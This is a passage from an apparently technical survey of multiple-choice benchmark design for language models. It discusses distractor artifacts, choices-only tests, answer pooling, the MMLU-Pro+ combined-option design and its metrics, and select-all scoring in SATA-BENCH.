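A model might also recognise the distractors it wrote and avoid them, but Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo gained no such advantage from the expansion.

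### How model-written distractors differ from human ones

Using several models to write distractors may add less variety than a designer would expect. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) gave five models the stems and correct answers of university and school science questions and asked for good distractors. The models often wrote the same distractors as one another, but seldom the same ones as in the original questions. The overlap was greatest among the three Qwen 3 models. Each question had only one set of original distractors, so the researchers couldn't test whether two teachers would agree with each other more than a teacher agrees with a model.

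They also tried a crude strategy that ignores the stem and always picks the option that Wikipedia covers most. To measure coverage, they retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to the whole option set and assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. With the original distractors, this strategy beat random guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points.

When models wrote the distractors, the strategy's score depended on which model wrote them. On the question set where the strategy had worked best, it scored 34.0% with the original distractors and 39.0% with those from the largest Qwen model. With distractors from Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, it scored only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Those distractors also give a clue to the answer, because a solver could do slightly better than guessing by avoiding the option that Wikipedia covers most.

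### Answering without the question

A *choices-only test* shows a model the options without the stem, to detect any clues in the options. If the options contained no useful information, the model could do no better than a *majority baseline*, which always gives the letter that is most often correct. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran this test with four models from 2023 on three benchmarks, with a few solved examples in the same format. The models beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The largest gap was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, which scored 58.5%.

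HellaSwag items require choosing the text that best continues a short description. People wrote the correct continuations and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed the correct answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore advise designers to produce all the options of an item in the same way. MMLU-Pro does not follow this advice where GPT-4-Turbo added options to questions that people had written.

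Models might also have memorized the answers. To test this, Balepur and colleagues gave models the stem with four identical options, four blank ones, or none, so only a model that had memorized the correct letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. The test would miss a model that had memorized an answer's text but not its letter, so it doesn't rule out contamination.

In another experiment, the models judged each option separately as true or false, still without the stem. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, they did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options had evidently helped.

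Such a comparison can show a solver what the question probably was. The options of the jacket item are £60, £75, £80, £100 and £125. Adding a quarter turns 80 into 100 and 100 into 125, while taking off a quarter turns 80 into 60 and 100 into 75. A solver could infer that something cost £80 and that its price changed by 25% more than once. The only option that combines a rise and a fall from £80 is £75. Working this out takes more reasoning than answering the original question. Every distractor comes from a real calculation, which makes the distractors informative but also gives away part of the stem.

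To test whether models can infer a question from its answer options, Balepur and colleagues asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy was usually close to that on the ordinary choices-only test, and in 11 of 12 cases it was higher than when the models received a random question instead. They also read a sample of the questions Llama 2 wrote for ARC. In the 43 cases where the model picked the correct option and its question had an answer among the options, 42% of the questions had the same meaning as the original, compared with none when the model picked a wrong option.

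A high choices-only score can therefore come from a superficial cue or from a reasonable inference about the missing question, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't show how the model answers when it can see the question, because a model that can use a cue may not need it then.

A designer can make both routes useless by writing several stems for one option set. In the jacket item, a single rise of 25% makes £100 correct, a single fall of 25% makes £60 correct, two rises of 25% make £125 correct, and a rise of 25% followed by a fall of 20% makes £80 correct. If a test contains all five versions, a solver who sees only the options will be right one time in five on average, whatever cues the options contain. Balepur and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which pairs of nearly identical questions have different answers. They also suggest reporting the choices-only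 score next to the ordinary one.

### Answer pooling

Teachers have long used a shared option set in matching exercises, a format that Haladyna considers underused. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, apply the idea to existing benchmarks under the name *answer pooling*. It requires no new options and works as follows:

1. Take N questions about the same passage, image or topic, each with k options.
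2. Combine all the options into one list, merge duplicates and shuffle the rest. If there are no duplicates, the list has M = kN options.
3. Show the model the N questions with the list, and have it assign an option to each question without using any option twice.
4. Record the share of questions with the correct option and the share of groups in which all N are correct.

The guessing floor for a whole group follows from counting the possible assignments. A guesser has M options for the first question, M − 1 for the next, and so on, and only one complete assignment is correct. The chance of hitting it is

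$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)\cdots(M-N+1)} = \frac{(M-N)!}{M!}.$$

Pooling the options from five questions with four options each gives N = 5 and M = 20. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ways to assign a different option to each question, so the chance of guessing all five correctly is about 5 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are separate. The chance of guessing a single question correctly falls from 25% to 5%.

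These floors apply to a solver who can't tell which options belong to which question, but models usually can. On QuALITY, a test of comprehension of long articles, between 82% and 97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A solver who could perfectly sort the list into the original sets would have the same chance of guessing correctly as before the options were pooled.

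Eltahir and colleagues tested eleven text models on QuALITY after removing every question that at least two of three screening models could answer without the article. This removed 49.7% of 3,972 questions, whereas guessing would have removed only 15.6%. Much of the original benchmark therefore did not require reading the article.

### Elimination credit

Pooling leaves the key in the list. A model that recognises the right answer should therefore do as well as before, provided that nothing else in the list also answers the question. A model that chose the key only because the other three options looked worse may now prefer an option from a neighbouring question. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the *elimination credit*:

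$$E = A_{\text{multiple choice}} - A_{\text{pooled}}.$$

On QuALITY it ranged from 0.03 to 0.24, or 3 to 24 percentage points. The last column of the table shows a control experiment.

| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit (points) | Unrelated pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 11.7 | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 | 90.3% |
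| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 | 76.1% |

Weaker models generally lost more, so the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models grew from 25 to 46 points. Their ranking changed little, but gpt-oss-120b fell behind Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU-Pro, where Eltahir and colleagues pooled three questions with ten options each, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost about one point and Gemma 4 26B lost 21.

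A pooled prompt is longer and more complicated than an ordinary item, which could lower scores even if elimination played no role. Eltahir and colleagues tested this with an *unrelated pool*, which kept the questions, keys and list length but replaced every wrong option with a correct answer from another group. All eleven models scored at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice. The researchers conclude that the format itself does not lower accuracy.

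That conclusion is a little too strong, because the control also removes each question's own distractors. This makes the task much easier, which could hide a moderate loss of accuracy caused by the format. In another experiment, which comes closer to separating the two effects, they kept each question's own options but grouped it with questions from other passages or fields. On GPQA, which has no passages, the average accuracy of five models was 35.9% with ordinary multiple choice, 29.3% with pooling inside a field and 31.7% with pooling across fields. Most of the loss remained even though the options added from other fields should have been easier to dismiss. The samples were small, with 67 groups across fields, but the result suggests that elimination may not explain the whole drop.

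Whether elimination deserves credit also depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor who rules out three of four diagnoses has shown medical knowledge, but a model can earn the same credit without showing any if it discards three options because they are badly written.

Eltahir and colleagues suggest that designers can keep a benchmark difficult by pooling more questions at a time. When they increased the number of questions per group from 3 to 6, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly fell from 34.8% to 9.0%, while its accuracy on single questions fell only from 69.5% to 63.9%. Most of the larger fall is due to the model needing six correct answers instead of three. If the answers in a group were independent, a model with these accuracies would get all three right 33.6% of the time and all six right 6.8% of the time.

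A pool can also contain a second correct answer to a question. Suppose one question asks what sank a ship, and the correct answer is "a reef", while another asks what the crew saw at dawn and has "rocks" among its options. Once the options are pooled, "rocks" may answer the first question too. Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for such cases, and at least two of them agreed on 113 of 1,500 questions, or 7.5%. These questions affected 83 of the 300 groups. Without those groups, the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly rose from 52.0% to 56.2%, though the flagged groups may also have been harder for other reasons. All three screening models were among the models under test. They could have missed some ambiguities, and nobody else checked for them.

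All the scores come from models that answered without a chain of thought. Eltahir and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could and set the gpt-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. With reasoning on, a model could compare each question with the whole list before answering, which might reduce the elimination credit. But it could also sort the options back into their original sets and eliminate wrong ones as before.

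### Removing answers from the pool

Pooling makes it simple to test whether a model notices that an answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the keys to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the models to write "none" for any question without an answer in the list. They didn't tell the models how many answers were missing. Because they knew which keys they had deleted, they could count two errors separately, answering a question whose key was gone and abstaining on one whose key was still there.

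| Model | Correct when the key was present | Answered when the key was gone | Abstained when the key was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.8% | 16.7% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75.0% | 27.8% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 69.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.0% | 67.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 99.3% | 0.0% |

The three Gemini models were almost equally accurate on the answerable questions but differed greatly in how often they answered questions with no correct option. Ordinary accuracy would not have shown this difference. Of the eight open-weight models, all but Gemma 4 26B answered between 87% and 100% of the questions with no correct option. Size made little difference among these seven models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters.

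A model could get a low rate in the middle column by abstaining on everything, so a low rate isn't enough on its own. Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on a fifth of the questions it could have answered. It gave a completely correct response, assigning every available answer and declining every missing one, in only 30.0% of groups, and five of the eleven models never gave one.

Missing answers were also harder to notice in difficult subjects. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 38% of the GPQA questions whose intended answer was missing, and 54% of such questions on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test with images. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since another option in the pool can occasionally be correct.

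The format also had a large effect. In the pooled format, Qwen3-32B answered 99.3% of the questions that had no key. The rate fell to 77.7% when it was given the same questions one at a time and allowed to write "none", and to 52.2% when "none" was printed as an option. With the printed option, however, it also rejected 10.9% of the questions whose key was present, compared with none in the pooled format.

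## Adding a second correct option

Deleting the correct option tests whether a model notices that it is missing. A designer can also add a correct option, so that the one a model would have chosen before is no longer the best. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did this in MMLU-Pro+, which includes the arithmetic item with the options 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". They expected a model that relies on a familiar link between question and answer to choose 9, and a model that judges every option to choose the combined one.

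### How MMLU-Pro+ alters its items

The authors added an option of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to 7,871 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro and left the other 4,161 unchanged. The added pairs are of three kinds:

| Kind of pair | X | Y | Items | Key of the altered item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Original key | New correct option written by GPT-4o | 3,718 | The combined option |
| Half-true | Original key | Random distractor from the item | 2,124 | The original key |
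| False | Random distractor from the item | Another random distractor | 2,029 | The original key |

For the arithmetic item, a half-true pair could be "Both 9 and 15 are correct", and a false pair could be "Both 11 and 14 are correct". The correct answer would still be 9 in both cases.

GPT-4o's instructions depended on the subject. For mathematical questions, it had to rewrite a number or equation in another format, so 9 became 36/4. For other questions, it had to find another correct answer or express the original one in a more complex way. The paper does not report how many of the 3,718 new options are separate answers and how many restate the original.

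They checked 100 items of each kind by hand but do not report how many faults they found. Even if all 100 true pairs were sound, the error rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or about 110 faulty items among the 3,718.

The half-true pairs carry over any errors left in MMLU-Pro. If 1% of its remaining distractors are correct, about 21 of the half-true pairs are fully true, and a model that chooses one of them loses a mark for a right answer. The false pairs are less likely to be mislabeled, because both distractors would have to be correct for the pair to be true.

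### What the untrue pairs prevent

If every combined option were true, a model could get all of the altered items right by always choosing "Both", without knowing anything about the subject. The half-true and false pairs are the best feature of the design because they reduce that strategy's score to 47%.

That is still a high score for a model with no knowledge of the subject. Another model might answer 70% of the original questions correctly but never choose a combined option. It would get all the true pairs wrong and 70% of the rest right, for a total of 37%. A single accuracy figure could rank these two models in the wrong order, so the benchmark needs to report results separately for each kind of pair.

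The untrue pairs also work as a control. They add an option with the same unusual wording, so if longer lists or the word "Both" confused models, accuracy should fall on these items too.

### Results for six models

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The last three columns show how many percentage points each model lost compared with the original items.

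| Model | Average accuracy on MMLU-Pro+ | Loss on true pairs | Loss on half-true pairs | Loss on false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 68.3% | 22.9 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.9% | 19.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 13.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 31.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.8% | 23.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 53.2% | 26.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Every model except Llama lost far more on true pairs than on the rest, and Llama's losses were closer together. The extra option and its wording therefore explain little of the loss on true pairs. This fits an experiment in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), where adding a false "All of the above" to four-option questions hardly changed how models compared with one another. Their scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.990. The correlation could be that high even if every model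 lost ten points, so it doesn't show that the scores themselves were stable.

The models lost between 13 and 31 points on true pairs. These losses are large, but they show that none of the models behaved like the associator from the second section. An associator would always choose the original key and get every true pair wrong, so it would lose its entire original score, which for these models was roughly 65 points or more. The models seem to have found the combined option on most of the questions they could originally answer.

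GPT-4o lost the most on the pairs it had helped to write. The paper presents this as evidence that helping to write them gave GPT-4o no unfair advantage. The result rules out a large advantage, but GPT-4o might have done even worse on pairs written by another model.

Newer models have long overtaken all six, and the dataset seems to have had little use since. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed no model, dataset or demonstration that cited the paper by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues. That is weak evidence because the site lists only its own content that links to the paper, but published results for current models are also hard to find.

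### The average for o1-preview

The paper reports that o1-preview had the smallest average loss, 7.5 points, and concludes that it coped best with the altered questions. But the paper's results by subject show o1-preview losing between 7.7 and 23.7 points in each of the 13 subjects with a usable figure, so its average loss can't be 7.5.

The fourteenth subject, computer science, explains the discrepancy. The table lists o1-preview's score there as 67.9% and its change as 67.9 points, with the double dash that marks an improvement elsewhere in the table. This would mean that o1-preview scored zero on the original questions. Most likely its original result was missing and a script treated it as zero. Counting computer science as a gain of 67.9 points gives exactly the reported average loss of 7.5 points, and the same method reproduces the averages of the other five models.

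Leaving out computer science for all six models changes the order:

| Model | Reported average loss | Average loss without computer science |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 7.5 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o | 14.3 | 13.5 |

By this measure, o1-preview was the second most affected model, almost level with GPT-4o. It still had the highest accuracy on the altered benchmark and led in nine of the 14 subjects, but the claim that it was the most resilient depends on the faulty average.

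The losses by kind of pair allow another check. If a model's results on the 4,161 unchanged questions stayed the same, its overall loss is the sum of its losses on each kind of pair, each multiplied by that kind's share of the whole test. This gives 8.3 points for o1-preview, the third-largest loss of the six models, and 6.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the smallest.

For the other five models, this calculation gives losses two to four points smaller than the reported averages. The gap may arise partly because the reported averages weight every subject equally, whatever its size. Variation between runs or a change of prompt may also contribute, since the authors do not say whether they collected both sets of scores under the same settings.

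### The Shortcut Selection Ratio

Accuracy doesn't show which wrong option a model chose. To find out whether models were sticking to their original answers, the authors defined the *Shortcut Selection Ratio* (SSR), which has two parts:

$$\mathrm{SSR}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{N_{\text{stayed wrong}}}{N_{\text{true pairs}}}, \qquad \mathrm{SSR}_{\text{partial}} = \frac{N_{\text{stayed partial}}}{N_{\text{true pairs}}}.$$

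A model "stayed wrong" if it chose the same distractor in the original and altered items. It "stayed partial" if it chose the original key both times, missing the combined option in the altered item. GPT-4o and Qwen2 72B had the highest ratios. The authors interpret these as signs of anchoring, or undue attachment to a first answer, but the models answered the two versions in separate runs.

The denominator causes a further problem. Both parts divide by all 3,718 true pairs, but a model can stay wrong only where it was wrong to begin with. The "stayed wrong" part therefore rises with a model's ordinary error rate, even if its tendency to repeat an error is the same. Two imagined models, each tested on 1,000 true pairs, show the effect:

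| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the original item | 500 | 200 |
| Repeats the wrong answer | 200 (40% of 500) | 80 (40% of 200) |
| SSR, stayed wrong | 20% | 8% |
| Right on the original item | 500 | 800 |
| Chooses only the original key again | 125 (25% of 500) | 200 (25% of 800) |
| SSR, stayed partial | 12.5% | 20% |

The two models are equally likely to repeat a wrong answer and equally likely to overlook the combined option. But the raw counts make the weaker model appear more than twice as likely to repeat an error, and the stronger model appear more likely to miss a second answer. Dividing each count by the number of items on which the model could have made that mistake would remove both distortions.

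Even a corrected ratio would need a baseline, because a model can repeat a wrong answer without taking a shortcut. For example, a model that calculates 4 × 8 as 36 will choose 8 in both versions because it makes the same arithmetic mistake twice. To isolate the effect of the new options, a researcher would also have to give the model the original item twice and count how often it repeats a wrong answer.

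### The Correct Pair Identification ratio

The authors' other measure covers all three kinds of pair. The *Correct Pair Identification* (CPI) ratio compares how often a model rightly chose a combined option with how often it wrongly chose one:

$$\mathrm{CPI} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{half-true}} + N_{\text{false}}}.$$

Each N is the number of times the model chose a combined option of that kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio (10.26), followed by o1-preview (8.49), Gemini 1.5 Pro (6.58), GPT-4o (5.32), Qwen2 72B (3.84) and Llama 3.1 405B (2.80).

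A model that could not tell true pairs from untrue ones would have a CPI of about 0.895. If it always chose "Both", it would pick 3,718 true pairs and 4,153 untrue ones. If it chose "Both" at random on only some of the items, both numbers would shrink by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. All six models were well above this baseline. Dividing their CPIs by the baseline corrects for the unequal group sizes. After this correction, Claude chose a combined option about 11.5 times as often when it was true as when it was not. The figure for Llama is 3.1.

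The ratio rewards caution too much. A model that accepts 10% of the true pairs and 0.5% of the untrue ones (372 and 21 items) would have a CPI of 17.7, far above Claude's. A model that accepts 90% of the true pairs and 10% of the untrue ones would have a CPI of only 8.1. If a model accepts a single true pair and no untrue ones, the ratio is infinite.

Subtracting one rate from the other, as the change-difference score does, avoids this problem. The cautious model would get 9.5 points and the other model 80. The paper does not report the rates, but its other results allow a rough estimate if we assume that the questions with true pairs were originally as hard for each model as its average question. Under this assumption, Llama chose about 59% of the true pairs and 19% of the untrue ones, a difference of 40 points. Claude chose about 57% and 5% (52 points), and GPT-4o chose about 43% and 7%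 (36 points).

These estimates help explain why Llama had the smallest loss on true pairs. It recognised second answers about as often as Claude did but accepted nearly four times as many untrue pairs, so part of its success came from a greater willingness to choose "Both". Llama did slightly better than GPT-4o by the difference in rates but ranks last by the CPI ratio.

### Whether 36/4 is a second answer

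All of these measures count 9 as an error when the options also include 36/4 and the combined option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview chose the combined option, and the other four models chose 9. GPT-4o could solve much harder problems, so it could probably calculate that 36 divided by 4 is 9.

The question is what number, multiplied by 4, equals 36. The only answer is 9, and 36/4 is another way of writing it. The combined option is true in that sense, but it doesn't add a second answer to discover. A teacher might even accept only 9, because writing 36/4 restates the problem without working it out.

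The item also penalizes a model for choosing 9, even though, according to its key, both 9 and 36/4 are correct. This scoring makes sense only under the exam convention that a solver should choose the most complete true option. Many people who have taken multiple-choice exams know this convention, but the paper mentions no instruction that explained it to the models. The checker from the second section could evaluate all twelve options perfectly and still choose 9 if it did not follow the convention.

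A model that chooses one correct option isn't necessarily rejecting the others, either. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Even when these models ranked every correct option above every distractor, they put most of the probability on a single correct option. They also gave different probabilities to identical copies of a correct option, depending partly on where each copy appeared in the list. The experiments did not include models that answer in text, but they show why a model that prefers 9 over 36/4 may not consider 36/4 wrong.

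Convention may not explain every error in MMLU-Pro+. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test in which models must select all the correct options, suggests that models can often identify individual correct answers but not how many there are. If the same happens in MMLU-Pro+, some of the errors reflect a real weakness.

The results by subject give some indication of how much restated answers matter. In six subjects where many answers are numbers (business, chemistry, computer science, engineering, maths and physics), GPT-4o lost an average of 23.6 points, compared with 7.2 in the other eight. The other models also lost more in the numerical subjects, even when o1-preview's faulty figure is excluded. This would be expected if many models got the number right but did not treat a rewritten version of it as another answer. However, the numerical subjects may contain more true pairs, and the paper does not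 report how many each subject has.

### A separate answer that is harder to verify

In the paper's other printed example, the added option makes a new claim instead of restating the original answer. The stem begins "The disadvantage of Grid search is". Grid search looks for good values for a model's settings by trying every combination from a fixed list. The combined option joins two of the listed answers, the original key ("It runs reasonably slow for multiple linear regression") and the new option from GPT-4o ("It is computationally expensive for large datasets"). Unlike with 9 and 36/4, one of these claims could be true and the other false, so a solver has to evaluate each of them.

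It is less clear that both are correct. Testing a combination usually takes longer on a larger dataset, so the added claim is true in practice. But this applies to any method that tests many combinations on the same data, so a strict examiner may not accept it as a disadvantage of grid search in particular. The phrase "the disadvantage" in the stem also suggests that there is only one.

The original key makes most sense if the grid covers the regression's coefficients, the numbers that determine how much each input variable, or feature, counts. With ten candidate values per coefficient, three coefficients give 1,000 combinations and ten give ten billion. By the same reasoning, grid search is a poor choice for data with many features, but the item lists that as an option and counts it as wrong.

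Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the combined option. The other five models all chose the new claim about large datasets on its own. Anchoring predicts the opposite, because it would favour the original key over a newly added option. These five answers also don't count towards either part of the Shortcut Selection Ratio, which includes only repeated choices. The simplest explanation is that the models rated the new claim as a better answer than the original key, and many experts might agree.

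The two examples show why true pairs are hard to write. A second option that only restates the first is easy to verify but gives a solver little to find. A separate answer is more worth finding, but the designer needs independent evidence that it is correct. Some questions avoid this problem because they have several answers that anyone can check. For example, "Which number has a square of 81?" has two answers, 9 and −9. A designer can prove that both are right, and a model that recalls only the familiar 9 will miss −9. Changing the stem to "Which numbers have a square of 81?" also removes the dispute over convention, because 9 alone is then an incomplete answer.

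### Clues in the altered option sets

The way MMLU-Pro+ builds its pairs also creates clues that don't depend on the stem. In the arithmetic item, a solver who sees only the options can tell that "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct" is a true pair because 36/4 equals 9. Half-true and false pairs usually join two different numbers, which cannot both answer a question with one numerical solution. A false pair such as "Both 8 and 32/4 are correct" would remove this clue, since its two parts are also equal and a solver would need the stem to rule it out.

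The number of options can also reveal the answer. A true pair adds both the new answer and the combined option, while the other pairs reuse existing options and add only the combined one. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a question that began with ten options, as most did, has twelve when the pair is true and eleven when it is not. A script could choose the combined option when there are twelve options. When there are eleven, it could pick one of the two options named in the pair, which would be right about a quarter of the time because half-true pairs contain the key. If the three kinds of pair occur in the same proportions among questions that began with ten options as in the whole dataset, the script would score about 61% on the altered versions of those questions without using the stems, compared with 8% to 9% for blind guessing.

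The six models probably did not benefit from this pattern, because a model that sees one item at a time cannot learn it. A model trained on the published dataset could learn it and score higher without judging the options any better. Designers can prevent this by adding a new distractor to every item with an untrue pair, so that all the altered items gain two options.

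## Selecting every correct option and judging compound statements

If 9 and 36/4 are both listed and 9 is correct, telling the solver to select every correct option makes clear that it should choose both. The instruction also requires the solver to judge every option. In a single-answer item, a solver that is sure of one option can stop because the others must be wrong, but in a select-all item, finding one correct option doesn't show how many remain.

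Letting models choose any number of options lowers their accuracy even when the tasks stay the same. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the same sets of candidate explanations in two forms, one that asked for a single choice and one that allowed any number. All eight scored lower when they could choose any number, by 4 to 9 points for the larger models and 28 for the smallest.

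### Scoring a set of options

Suppose an item asks "Which of these numbers divide 36 without a remainder?" and lists 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16. The correct set G is 4, 6, 9 and 12. If a model selects the set P, the usual measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{count difference} = |P| - |G|.$$

*Precision* is the share of selected options that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct options that the model selected. *Exact match* gives a point only if the model selects every correct option and no others. *Count bias* is the number of selected options minus the number of correct options, averaged over all items. It is negative if the model tends to select too few options.

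| Selection | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 0 | 100% | 50% | −2 |
| 4, 6, 8, 9 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 | 0 | 80% | 100% | +1 |
| 4, 6, 9, 12 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All eight | 0 | 50% | 100% | +4 |

Exact-match scoring is harsh. Guessing a non-empty set of options at random has a 1 in 255 chance of being right on this eight-option item, compared with 1 in 8 if the item had a single answer. A solver that judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

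Partial credit raises scores but may not change which model ranks first. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, also scores the overlap between the two sets, |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|, which would give the first selection in the table 50%. This raised scores by a median of 9 points on questions about one video and 18 points on questions about several. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.98.

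### Models that select too few options

Researchers at Amazon applied these measures to 27 models in *SATA-BENCH*, which has 1,604 items with two or more correct options. Most items ask which labels fit a text. One asks for the topics of a news report about a tender for soft wheat. Wheat and grain are correct, while barley, retail, money supply and sugar are not. The researchers told the models that each item had more than one correct answer.

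| Solver | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Count bias | Selected the right number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.8% | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 46.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.2% | 84.6% | 72.4% | −0.57 | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.9% | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 22.1% |
| Crowd workers | 17.9% | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact match score. Of the 27 models, 24 had precision above 80%, and 25 selected too few options on average. Llama 3.1 70B tied for the highest precision but missed about one correct option per item. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

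The best exact-match score seems less poor given that an exact match requires a correct judgement on every option. The items have about 9.4 options on average, so a solver that judged 91% of options correctly, with independent errors, would get an exact match on about 41% of items.

Count bias can also hide errors. GPT-4.1 selected too many options on some items and too few on others, so its average was almost exactly right even though it selected the right number on fewer than half of the items. When o3 selected the right number, it had the right set about nine times in ten.

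When the researchers told three of the models how many options were correct, average exact match rose from 33.0% to 54.0%. When they instead gave the average number of correct options across the whole benchmark, exact match fell to 27.3%. They take this as evidence that not knowing the number of correct options contributes to the low scores.

However, the number of correct options can also help a model judge individual options, as well as decide when to stop. Suppose a model selects 4, 6 and 9 as divisors of 36, is uncertain about 12 and rejects the rest. If the prompt states that four options are correct, the model will add 12, because the hint resolves its uncertainty about the arithmetic. The 21-point gain therefore overstates how much models lose by miscounting alone. Even with the hint, they got 46% of the items wrong.

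Another experiment split each item into several single-answer items, one for each correct option. The three models got every part right for 45.5% of the original items. Exact match fell to 30.5% when a prompt asked them to consider each option in turn. But this was a poor test of whether judging options one by one helps, because the prompt also included an instruction to "choose the best answer" from four candidates, although the items had several correct answers and up to 15 options.

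### Probabilities that must add up to one

The seven smallest models in SATA-BENCH often failed to write their answers in the required format, so the researchers selected every option whose letter had a probability above a threshold tuned on 100 items. These models scored between 2% and 15%, partly because of this method. Probabilities add up to one, so a model that gives most of its probability to one correct option has little left for the others.

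Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids this competition. It raised the exact-match score of Microsoft's Phi-3 7B from 3.0% to 25.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 6.3% to 25.6%. But a small version of DeepSeek R1 answered yes far too often, and its score fell from 8.9% to 0.1%.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, an October 2026 study of decision models, measured how unevenly these models divide probability among correct options. One question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older and lists ten passages. Two of these give the players' dates of birth, and a solver needs both. The decision model Jev gave Rubin's passage a probability of 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07. A threshold of 0.25, which Jev's developer uses as an example, would select only Rubin's passage.

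Across three models and three datasets, the probabilities of the most and least likely correct options differed by an average of 55 to 74 percentage points. Some correct options may be more relevant than others, but the average gap was still 17 to 79 points among five identical copies of one option. Two of the three models picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers.

Removing the most probable correct option from each list raised the average probability of the next one from between 0.11 and 0.19 to between 0.53 and 0.71. The models also ranked every correct option above every distractor in 52% to 85% of lists. But even the best threshold for each model and dataset, chosen using the correct answers, recovered the exact set of correct options in only 34% to 64% of cases. These thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, so low that few people would choose them in advance.

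The Amazon researchers built *Choice Funnel*, a procedure that uses this rise in probability after a removal. It selects the most probable option, removes it from the list and repeats the question. After the first round it adds "None of the above", which gives the model an explicit way to stop. It also stops when one option receives more than 90% of the probability, a sign that no other correct option remains. With a correction for the models' preference for certain option letters, Choice Funnel raised Phi-3 7B's score to 29.3% and Qwen2.5-14B's to 27.8%, slightly above their scores with yes-or-no questions.

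Yes-or-no questions don't reliably help either. For the three decision models, they lowered the best exact-match score in eight of nine model-dataset pairs.

### What the human score says about the labels

The crowd workers' 17.9% on SATA-BENCH could mean that the items are hard, that the workers made little effort, or that careful readers can't reproduce the labels. The workers could look up terms online, had to spend at least two minutes on each item and knew that it had at least two correct options. The researchers collected nine answers per item, discarded careless ones and randomly selected one of the rest. The score therefore reflects one non-expert answer per item, and a majority vote might have done better.

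Some of the labels may also be wrong. The labels for the toxic-language items came from scores that a computer program assigned to each text. For the legal items, EU staff chose each document's labels from a list of 7,201 concepts, and the researchers drew distractors at random from the rest. A distractor may therefore fit the document, and a careful solver who selected it would lose the point.

At least two annotators checked each item, and a third resolved disagreements. But the annotators could see the original labels and the answers of four models, including versions of Claude 3.7, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5. This may have steered them towards those answers, and the benchmark then ranked the same models. A better reference would be how often two specialists working separately select the same set of options. If they agreed on only half of the items, 41.8% would be close to the practical maximum.

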